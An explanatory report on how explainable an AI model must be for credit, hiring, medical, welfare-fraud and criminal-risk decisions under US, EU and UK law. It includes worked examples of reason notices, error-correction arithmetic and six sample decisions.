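### Unequal results and the end of the effects test

An accurate list of reasons doesn't reveal whether a lender refuses one group more often than another. Regulation B used to address this separately through an "effects test", which it had contained since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under this principle, which lawyers call disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and has no legitimate justification. Nobody has to prove that the lender meant to discriminate.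 This matters for AI models because their worst faults are often unintended, like the choice of medical costs as the target in the hospital score.

The CFPB removed the test in April 2026. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, but lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court found in the laws on employment and housing. The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear liability will consider race when designing their policies, or will avoid new methods.

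The best evidence against this reading is a Senate report on the 1976 version of the act. It said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and it cited the employment cases as guides. The CFPB acknowledges the report but gives the text of the act more weight. *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint in a lawsuit against the rule, argues that Congress, regulators and courts had consistently taken the opposite view for fifty years.

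The rule has applied since July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, and that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. The article predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well side with the agency.

Regulation B now covers only deliberate discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy for race or sex. A lender therefore has less legal pressure to search for a less discriminatory model than it did a year ago. Some pressure remains because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims, and because the court hearing the present case could restore the effects test. In either event, records of approvals by group would be the lender's main defence.

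### Guidance for banks

US bank supervisors also replaced their guidance on models in April 2026. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, describes how banks should develop, validate and monitor their models. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, having independent experts challenge the model, and checking vendors' models even when their code is secret.

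Explainability is optional under the guidance, which mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as ways to check whether a model's design is sound. A bank could therefore validate a fully opaque model if the tests were thorough.

The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to rate loan applications must work out suitable controls itself. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so more rules may follow.

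### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

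In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed an apparent gap in these rights. Before then, a credit agency could argue that it only produced a score, and the lender could argue that a person made the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The law still covers the score if an employee just clicks "confirm" on every refusal.

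The court then had to decide what "meaningful information" is. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it disclosed even suggested that she was creditworthy.

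An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other people's scores from the same year, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) took a different approach:

- People have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.
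- A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.
- A national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

A company also can't withhold information by declaring its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

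A fully explainable scorecard doesn't automatically satisfy the ruling, because emailing the formula to applicants explains nothing to most of them. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model may also fail, because it can be plausible without describing the principles actually applied. The ruling's suggestion of telling applicants how different data would have changed the result helps partially explainable models most, because a lender can confirm the answer by running the model again.

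### The AI Act and its later dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help police estimate the risk of reoffending. Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, avoiding too much trust in it, and overruling or stopping it.

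Both articles protect the people who use the system more than those it assesses. They also leave the provider to judge how much transparency is enough. A partially explainable credit model could meet their requirements fairly easily. The provider of a fully opaque model would have to rely on performance data, warnings about known weaknesses and a workable procedure for overruling the model.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates:

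| System | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Credit, hiring, law enforcement and other uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use and intended for public authorities | Must comply by August 2, 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 may stay outside the new rules for years, while a bank that installs the same model a month later must comply. The amendment also lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which removes one legal obstacle to comparing results by group.

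Article 86 gives the person affected the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. It will matter most where a person makes the decision but bases it on a system's output, since the GDPR already covers fully automated refusals.

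It is unclear whether anyone can use this right today. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2027, but not the chapter that contains Article 86. The article has therefore formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The exemption for older systems may narrow its scope further. A deployer that expects to owe these explanations by the end of 2027 should make sure now that its vendor can supply them.

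### One refused loan under both laws

The applicant in the logistic regression example has two missed payments, high debt and a recent job. The model estimates a 55 percent risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 50 percent.

Under Regulation B, the lender first has to pick the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other with the average among all applicants. Suppose the averages are as follows, with higher numbers meaning more risk:

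| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Debt | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Length of employment | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Compared with all applicants, this applicant was refused mainly because of missed payments, which are by far the largest factor, with a difference of 1.2. If the comparison is only with applicants who just passed, the main reason is debt, followed by length of employment. Missed payments are then not a reason at all, because people near the cut-off tend to have even more of them than this applicant. Both answers are exact and come from a fully explainable model, and the commentary accepts both methods. A lender may not omit a principal reason and can list about four, so the safest notice would list all three factors.

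For an additive model, each factor's difference from the average of all applicants is also its Shapley value, and a lender with boosted trees can use Shapley values in a similar way. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but boosted trees have no separate points for each factor, so the lender has no exact result to compare with. The lender should at least check that the model would approve the loan if the listed factors had typical values.

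In the EU, a lender that refuses a loan based solely on the score must give the applicant a fuller explanation. It could write that it used records of missed payments, debt and employment, that the two missed payments counted most, and that it would have approved the loan if the debt had been low or the employment long. The lender must also offer a review by a person who can change the decision.

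| Model | US notice | EU explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Principal reasons, taken directly from the points | The factors and their effect in plain language, with exact changes that would have led to approval |
| Boosted trees | Principal reasons, estimated by a method that the lender has tested | The data used and their general effect, with changes confirmed by running the model again |
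| Tabular foundation model | Principal reasons, estimated and harder to verify | The same, with changes confirmed on the same version and the same table of past borrowers |

A lender that uses the foundation model also has to store the table of past borrowers as it was on the day of the refusal, because new entries can change the result. If the lender explains the decision by pointing to similar borrowers, it may reveal their personal data, which could send the dispute to a court or data protection authority.

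The explanation of principles is also least detailed for this model. The lender can report that lower debt would have led to approval, but it can't describe how the network weighs one past borrower against another. National courts have to decide whether the confirmed changes are enough by themselves. Complying with both laws is harder with a language model that writes its own reasons, because nobody can show that those reasons are the factors it used.

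### Job applications

US federal law doesn't generally require an employer to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act does bar discrimination in employment, and since 1971 the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under it, which challenge a practice for its unequal results. If a screening tool rejects one group far more often, the employer has to show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business. Evidence that high scorers do the job better would help show this, but a readable scorecard doesn't prove it.

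Federal agencies are now less likely to bring disparate-impact cases, because a presidential order of April 2025 made it policy to end the use of this kind of liability wherever possible. An order can't repeal Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue. In 2025, the CFPB also withdrew its 2024 guidance on algorithmic scores in hiring. Local rules such as New York City's Local Law 144 require audits and notices but don't give applicants a right to reasons for a rejection.

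An applicant in the EU has a stronger claim to an explanation. The GDPR lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a significant automated decision, and from December 2027 hiring systems will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. An employer that lets a language model reject applicants would struggle to explain the principles applied. If the model only extracts facts and a scorecard assigns them points, the employer can show each applicant the facts and the points.

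### The United Kingdom after the 2025 act

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without human involvement if they provide safeguards. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

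The safeguards require an organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. When judging this, the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A recruiter who spends five seconds on each score before approving a rejection is unlikely to count as meaningfully involved.

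The act doesn't require a fully explainable model. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, and the Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. British judges don't have to follow rulings that the EU's court has made since Brexit, but they may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account. A lender that operates in both markets would find it simpler to write one explanation that meets the EU standard.

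A right to human review has limited value if the reviewer sees only the score. Someone reviewing a boosted-tree decision can check the applicant's data and test how changing them affects the result, but someone reviewing an opaque rating of free text has to assess the application from scratch.

### Medical devices

Medical regulators first ask whether a device is safe and works for its intended use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and requires more evidence for new or riskier ones. The EU requires a clinical evaluation. Neither the FDA nor the EU requires a model whose workings people can understand, and a network like the one in the MASAI breast screening trial can meet their requirements with test results.

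In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should clearly communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". For example, they should tell a radiologist which patients and machines they tested the device on, how it performed for different groups, and where it tends to fail.

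Explainability does have one important legal effect in the United States. Since 2016, software that supports doctors' decisions has fallen outside the definition of a medical device if it meets several conditions. Among other things, it must not analyse medical images and must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. A published stroke score such as CHADS₂ meets these conditions. A sepsis score from secret boosted trees would have difficulty meeting them, and a medical image classifier can't. Developers can therefore avoid FDA review for some tools by making them explainable, while those who choose an opaque model generally have to produce evidence that it works.

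### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

When a public authority uses a model, citizens can't choose another provider, and constitutional or human rights law may apply. The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It did not publish the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data.

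In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it could not verify the government's claims about how the system worked, including how simple it was. People could not defend themselves against a risk report they might never learn about. No one could check whether the system was biased against the poorer neighbourhoods where the authorities had used it. The government did not appeal.

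SyRI failed in court because it was secret, not because it was complex. The court might have viewed an opaque model more favorably if its tests had been published, the people it flagged had been notified and an independent auditor had been given access, but it didn't have to decide that.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was less strict in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing even though the defendant couldn't see how the company calculated them. The court required written warnings, including one about the tool's secrecy, and said that the score must not determine the sentence. Judges must therefore decide how much weight to give a score, with little basis for doing so when they can't see how it was calculated.

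### No general ban on opaque models

None of these laws prohibits a model simply because nobody can understand how it works. The AI Act does ban some uses outright, including predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. That ban depends on the use and the basis of the prediction, so it applies to a short rule list as much as to a deep network.

The requirement to give accurate reasons comes closest to banning opaque models in practice. A US lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people credit if it can't identify the real reasons for the refusals, and an EU lender has a similar problem if it can't explain the principles it applied. This rules out some fully opaque models for credit but leaves most partially explainable ones available. In medicine, strong evidence of performance can make up for a lack of explanation. In the United States,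 a hiring tool can be lawful without giving applicants an explanation, so an employer that wants to give one has to choose a suitable model even though the law doesn't require it.

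## Choosing a level for a particular decision

Even where the law requires reasons for a decision, it often lets the deployer choose the level of explainability. The right choice depends on the decision and on measurements the deployer has to make itself. The order in which models are built also matters, because an organisation that already has a working opaque model has little reason to build a simpler one.

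### Seven steps

1. Write down the decision, what happens after each possible answer, and how the organisation decides now. Measure how often the present method is wrong, because a new model can beat its rivals and still do worse than the loan officers it would replace.
2. Check the legal minimums and drop any type of model that can't meet them.
3. Build the best explainable model first, trying several types.
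4. Train the strongest rivals of any kind and measure the accuracy gap, preferably on cases from a later period.
5. Test the best candidate at each level for bias, using the same groups and outcomes.
6. Find out whether people notice and correct each model's errors. Staff can work through a few hundred past cases with known outcomes while someone counts the errors they correct and the right answers they spoil.
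7. Choose a model, record the reasons and set a date for review.

In the UK, the second step is now partly about appeals. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the rules since the 2025 act as "a right of challenge with safeguards". A model is a poor candidate there if nobody could properly review a challenged decision.

Starting with an explainable model can also improve less explainable models trained on the same data, because it can reveal errors in that data. People who read the pneumonia model's curves found that staff had entered a heart rate of zero for most patients. The builders of a neural network trained on the same records might never have noticed the error.

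The record should let someone who wasn't involved understand and repeat the choice. It needs the versions of all the candidate models, the accuracy gap with its margin of error, the bias results, the name of the person who approved the choice and the findings that would reverse it. A lender might write that it will reconsider its scorecard if a competing model makes two more correct decisions per hundred for two years in a row. The review date depends on how soon outcomes are known and how fast competing models improve. Loans can take two years to default, but tabular foundation models improved so much between 2025 and 2026 that a lender should repeat the comparison every year.

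### Two official frameworks

The ICO's *Task 3*, part of the regulator's guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions, starts with the field and the impact of the decision. Lending has strict standards for justifying decisions, while medicine has strict standards for testing. Impact can differ even when the technique is the same, as when one random forest sorts applicants at a licensing agency and another sorts patients in an emergency department. The ICO also suggests measuring the existing system's performance and interpretability as a baseline for judging whether the benefits of a more complex system outweigh its drawbacks.

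The choice also depends on the data. Because of the risk of discrimination, the ICO advises deployers to prefer interpretable models and avoid "black boxes" when the data describe people's circumstances and behaviour. It gives the same advice for unconventional data, such as readings from a phone's battery monitor, and expects deployers to state what each item indicates about a person. It accepts more complex models for biological and physical data, and tells deployers to weigh safety and performance heavily when the stakes are high. This division is useful but imperfect. Neural networks can identify patients' race from X-rays, and the ICO itself warns that biological data can raise problems of bias.

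Under the ICO's guidance, a deployer should use a black box only if it has considered the risks in advance, can manage them and can add explanation tools that are good enough for the field. The ICO counts ensembles such as boosted trees as black boxes, so a British lender that prefers them to a scorecard should expect to have to meet all three conditions, even though its model is partially explainable.

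The ICO has not finished updating its related guidance for the 2025 act. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft from March, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets standards for insurance regulators, published a comparable paper in July 2025. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises its advice. Insurers could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional ones. They could also choose a simpler model if the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak. This advice is close to the ICO's position.

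The two frameworks differ on models that nobody can explain well enough. The ICO makes adequate explanation a condition of use, whereas the IAIS lets an insurer compensate with documented safeguards, such as tighter control of data and human oversight. On a strict reading of the ICO's advice, a hospital could hardly use a scan reader with poor saliency maps, even one that had done well in trials. However, the ICO asks only for a "domain-appropriate" level of explanation, and what level is appropriate in medicine is open to argument. The IAIS approach fits evidence like the MASAI trial better, but it depends on the safeguards being effective.

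Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further in a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, which gives their own views and not the institution's. They suggest that regulators could waive explainability standards for a model that falls only slightly short of them and is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability frequently, install automatic cut-offs for extreme conditions and be ready to stop using it quickly. A bank that wanted such a waiver would need to measure carefully how much more accurate its model is than simpler ones.

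### Which way each factor points

**Consequences of error.** People cite high stakes as a reason to favour explanation and as a reason to favour accuracy. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that when the consequences are substantial, a marginally less accurate model may be acceptable if it is much easier to understand. Hammann and Wouters cite a study by Baryannis and colleagues in which costly mistakes made accuracy more important. Which matters more depends on whether explanations prevent more harm than the lost accuracy causes. Explanations are more likely to prevent harm when staff know relevant facts that the model lacks. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant has just inherited a house can use a list of the model's reasons to judge how much the inheritance should change the result.

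**The longer a deployer waits to learn whether a model's predictions were right**, the more it depends on reading the model to find its faults. A card company often learns within weeks that a payment was fraudulent, so it can catch a failing opaque model early, whereas a transplant team may wait ten years to learn how long a kidney lasts. Fast feedback helps less if it covers only some people, such as the applicants an employer hired.

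Reasons for a decision are more useful in lending and hiring than in emergency diagnosis because the person affected can act on them. A loan applicant who learns that missed payments caused a refusal can correct errors in the record or wait until old missed payments expire. A patient with a suspected stroke can't do anything comparable in the time available, but may want the reasons later to make a complaint.

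If past outcomes are biased, the model with the higher measured accuracy may actually be the less accurate one. Suppose supervisors have rated 1,000 employees and misjudged 100 of them, all part-time workers. A complex model that reproduces every rating is 100 percent accurate on the records but wrong about 100 people. A simpler model that ignores working hours might be right about everyone but score only 90 percent. Such bias favours an explainable model, because someone reading the model may notice that it marks down part-time workers. A deployer should also look for a better outcome to predict before comparing models.

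**Gaming.** People may change their behaviour to suit a published rule. This is welcome if it makes them better candidates, since a borrower who pays on time to gain points is also safer to lend to. It is harmful if they can easily change an input without becoming better candidates, for example by pasting keywords from the job advertisement into a CV. The deployer can verify such inputs or drop them. If it still needs secrecy, it can keep a readable rule list confidential and show it to an auditor. The risk of gaming can therefore justify withholding a rule from the public, but not using a model that the deployer's own staff can't follow.

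Someone has to defend a wrong decision to a customer, a patient's family or a court, and exact reasons make that easier. Buying the model from a vendor doesn't remove this duty. In Singapore, financial firms will be accountable for AI that other companies supply, under new guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*). The guidelines, issued in October 2026, also make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risks (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). They apply in phases from October 2027.

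Many firms would struggle to meet such a duty. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by two UK regulators in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. Regulators disagree about how to treat bought models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought model unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it, while Japan's regulator accepts that firms may have to validate such a model using the best information they can get.

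One way to combine the factors is to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it, and to set controls in proportion. A draft of the Singapore guidelines proposed this, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Reliance is the easiest of the three to change. For example, a hospital that can't explain a model can rely on it less by having a doctor read every scan.

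### How many errors people would have to correct

The citizens' juries compared systems that were right 75, 85 and 95 percent of the time. In 1,000 decisions, these systems make 250, 150 and 50 errors. If nobody corrects the opaque system's errors, people using the fully explainable system have to correct 200 of its 250 errors to match it, or 80 percent. With the partially explainable system, they have to correct 100 of 150, or two-thirds. In both cases they must add no errors of their own. In general,

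share to correct = (E − O) / E

where E is the number of errors the more explainable model makes and O is the number the opaque model makes.

| Accuracy of the two models | Errors per 1,000, more explainable model | Errors per 1,000, opaque model | Share people must correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 95% | 250 | 50 | 80% |
| 85% and 95% | 150 | 50 | 67% |
| 85% and 86% | 150 | 140 | 7% |
| 94% and 95% | 60 | 50 | 17% |
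| 98% and 99% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

A one-point accuracy gap is far easier to make up than a 20-point gap, as long as both models make many errors. When errors are rare, even one point can be hard to make up. A deployer should therefore consider the ratio of the models' error rates as well as the difference in accuracy.

The simple formula flatters the explainable model, because people also overrule correct decisions and may catch some of the opaque model's errors. A fuller version is

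share to correct = (E − O + a + dO) / E

Here a is the number of correct decisions that people wrongly overrule when they use the explainable model, and d is the share of the opaque model's errors that they correct, after subtracting any they add. The lender's models are 85 and 86 percent accurate, so the explainable model makes 10 more errors per 1,000 decisions. If staff wrongly overrule 2 percent of its 850 correct decisions, they add 17 errors. If they would also have corrected 10 percent of the opaque model's 140 errors, the gap grows by another 14. To match the opaque model, they have to correct 41 of the explainable model's 150 errors, or 27 percent.

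There is little evidence on how many errors people correct, and it is not encouraging. In the experiment with hospital clinicians, heat maps undid only about a fifth of the harm from a biased model, and even that could have been chance. A fifth is far below the 80 percent needed under the juries' figures. It would be enough to close a one-point gap under the simple formula, but not under the fuller one. Exact reasons may work better than heat maps, so the sixth step includes a test with the deployer's own staff.

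Appeals can correct only wrongful refusals, because a borrower who wrongly gets a loan has no reason to appeal. If 60 percent of the errors are wrongful refusals, appeals can never correct 80 percent of all errors, however good the explanations are. With the one-point gap, the lender would have 90 wrongful refusals and, by the simple formula, would need to correct 10 of them, or one in nine.

The calculation also weights all errors equally and counts explanations as useful only for correcting them. A lender can replace the error counts with financial costs, but it can't easily put a price on treating people with respect, which job seekers seemed to value regardless of a system's error rate. A deployer that chooses an explainable model for that reason should record the reason and the number of extra errors it expects.

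### Mixed designs

A deployer can use an opaque model to find patterns and then put those patterns into an explainable one. The ICO found that banks and insurers increasingly do this, running opaque "challenger" models in the background and using interpretable models for the decisions that affect customers.

The lender's network was right on 8,600 of 10,000 test cases, and its additive model was right on 8,500. Staff could study the 300 cases that only the network got right. If many of these applicants were seasonal workers with low income in the month they applied, the lender could replace monthly income with yearly income. If this change corrected 90 of the 300 cases but introduced 20 new errors elsewhere, the additive model would be right on 8,570, and the gap would shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.3. The lender should confirm the gain on new cases, because it chose the change after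 looking at these.

CALM finds the conditions for its separate curves in this way, and it matched or beat an EBM with pairs on more than half of its test datasets. But an input found using the opaque model may be one that nobody can interpret. The ICO therefore tells deployers to state what any such input represents and why it is a sensible reason for a decision.

Another option is to use an explainable model for the easy cases and refer the rest to an opaque model or a person. Suppose a scorecard makes 40 errors on the 800 applications furthest from the cut-off and 60 on the other 200, while an opaque model would make 38 and 50. If the lender uses the opaque model only for the 200 hard cases, the total is 90 errors, compared with 100 for the scorecard alone and 88 for the opaque model alone. The lender gets most of the extra accuracy and can still give 800 applicants exact reasons. But it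 can't do so for the 200 borderline applicants, who may have the most to gain from an appeal, so it might prefer to refer them to a person.

MASAI tested a related design, in which an opaque model sorted the mammograms and radiologists made the decisions. The radiologists found more cancers with 44 percent less reading.

Staff can also see both models' answers side by side. The lender's two models disagree on 500 of the 10,000 cases, and the network is right on 300 of those. A reviewer who decides the 500 cases must be right more than 60 percent of the time to do better than the network alone. At 70 percent, the number of correct decisions rises from 8,600 to 8,650. Both models are wrong on another 1,200 cases, so their agreement does not prove that a decision is correct.

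This arrangement can easily become dishonest. If staff follow the network but send the applicant the additive model's reasons, the applicant gets a false explanation of the decision. The ICO advises treating a challenger model as a full production model, with the same standards of explanation, once its results reach the people who decide.

### Six decisions

**Loan refusal.** A lender should use a fully explainable model, such as a scorecard or an additive model with perhaps a dozen curves. The accuracy gap on tabular credit data is usually small, applicants can act on reasons, and the law requires the lender to give them. The main argument against this choice is that, at a million applications a year, a gap of half a percentage point means 5,000 more wrong decisions, many of them refusals of people who would have repaid. If the lender finds a gap of that size, it should first try to close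 it by studying the cases that only the more accurate model gets right. If a gap of several points remains, boosted trees become the better choice, provided the lender tests the reasons it gives and confirms the counterfactuals.

**Hiring shortlist.** An employer should score applications with a published scorecard and use a language model, if at all, only to extract the facts. High accuracy means less here than in lending, because it is measured against supervisors' ratings, which are a doubtful measure of good work. The scorecard also gives rejected applicants reasons they can use to improve. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026) reports that the ICO expects employers to work with developers to test for bias, which is easier when the scorecard lists each fact separately with its points.

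A fair criticism of scorecards is that they reward conventional careers and may miss a self-taught programmer whom a language model reading the whole application would have picked out. The employer should interview a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and add a line to the scorecard for any strength it repeatedly misses. If the model's direct ratings still predict performance much better than the scorecard, the employer could use them to add people to the shortlist, but not to remove anyone.

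**Stroke scan.** A hospital can use a fully opaque model if tests on its own scanners and patients show that it works and a doctor also reads every scan. No model that people can follow from pixels to diagnosis is competitive. The decision is urgent, later scans and the patient's progress usually show fairly soon whether it was right, and the doctor can examine the area that the system marks.

However, the doctor may not be an independent check on the system. Clinicians have followed a biased model even when shown its heat maps, and a tired doctor at night may accept a result of "no bleeding". Wrongly accepting that result can be fatal, because the drugs that dissolve a clot make bleeding worse. Doctors should record their own reading before they see the system's, unless this would delay treatment. The hospital should also review a random sample of scans on which the doctor and the system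 agreed, because their shared errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

**Organ matching.** This decision has two parts that call for different treatment: a prediction of how long a kidney would last in each patient, and a rule for choosing between patients. Suppose the kidney would probably last 12 years in Ana, who has waited one year, and 10 years in Ben, who has waited six. If each year of waiting adds half a point to the predicted years, Ben gets the kidney by 13 points to 12.5, but if waiting adds nothing, Ana gets it. Accuracy tests can't settle how much waiting should count, so the rule should be public and fully explainable.

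A more complex model can supply the prediction if it clearly beats an additive one on transplants from later years. Much of the data is tabular, so the gap may be small. Almost all the jurors would object to giving up accuracy here, because a worse match can waste a kidney. However, they were choosing between hypothetical systems whose accuracy differed by 20 points. A transplant service should measure the real gap and use the better predictor in the public rule. Patients could then see how the rule used their predicted years, though not always how the model calculated them.

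A court judging whether a defendant will reoffend should use a fully explainable model or none. In Broward County, neither COMPAS nor more complex methods were clearly more accurate than the three-rule list, so an opaque model would take away a defendant's ability to contest the score without a clear gain in accuracy. With the rule list, a defendant can check the count of prior offences and dispute the rule that applies only to men.

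The more troubling objection is that a short, clear rule can make a bad prediction look legitimate. A readable model trained on arrest records inherits whatever bias the police had, and the three-rule list is wrong about one person in three. These are reasons to limit what courts use the score for. If a court uses it to offer someone a place on a support programme, a wrong score risks wasting the place, but using it to detain someone risks taking away an innocent person's freedom. An explainable model is acceptable for offering support, but its error rate is too high for detention, however explainable it is.

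**Fraud screening.** A bank or public authority can use a partially explainable model, such as boosted trees, to decide which cases to investigate. Fraudsters change their methods, so the model needs frequent retraining, and investigators soon learn whether a suspicion was justified. They need to know which inputs raised the score so they know where to look. The authority can keep the exact thresholds secret, but it should publish the kinds of data it uses and give an independent auditor full access. A penalty should depend on the evidence investigators find and never on the score.

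Most of the people a fraud-detection model flags may be honest. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about six in seven investigations are of honest people. If the authority stops their payments while it investigates, it punishes them on the score alone. It should keep paying until it has evidence, and tell people afterwards that it checked them. It should also investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, because otherwise it will learn only about the kinds of fraud the model already detects.
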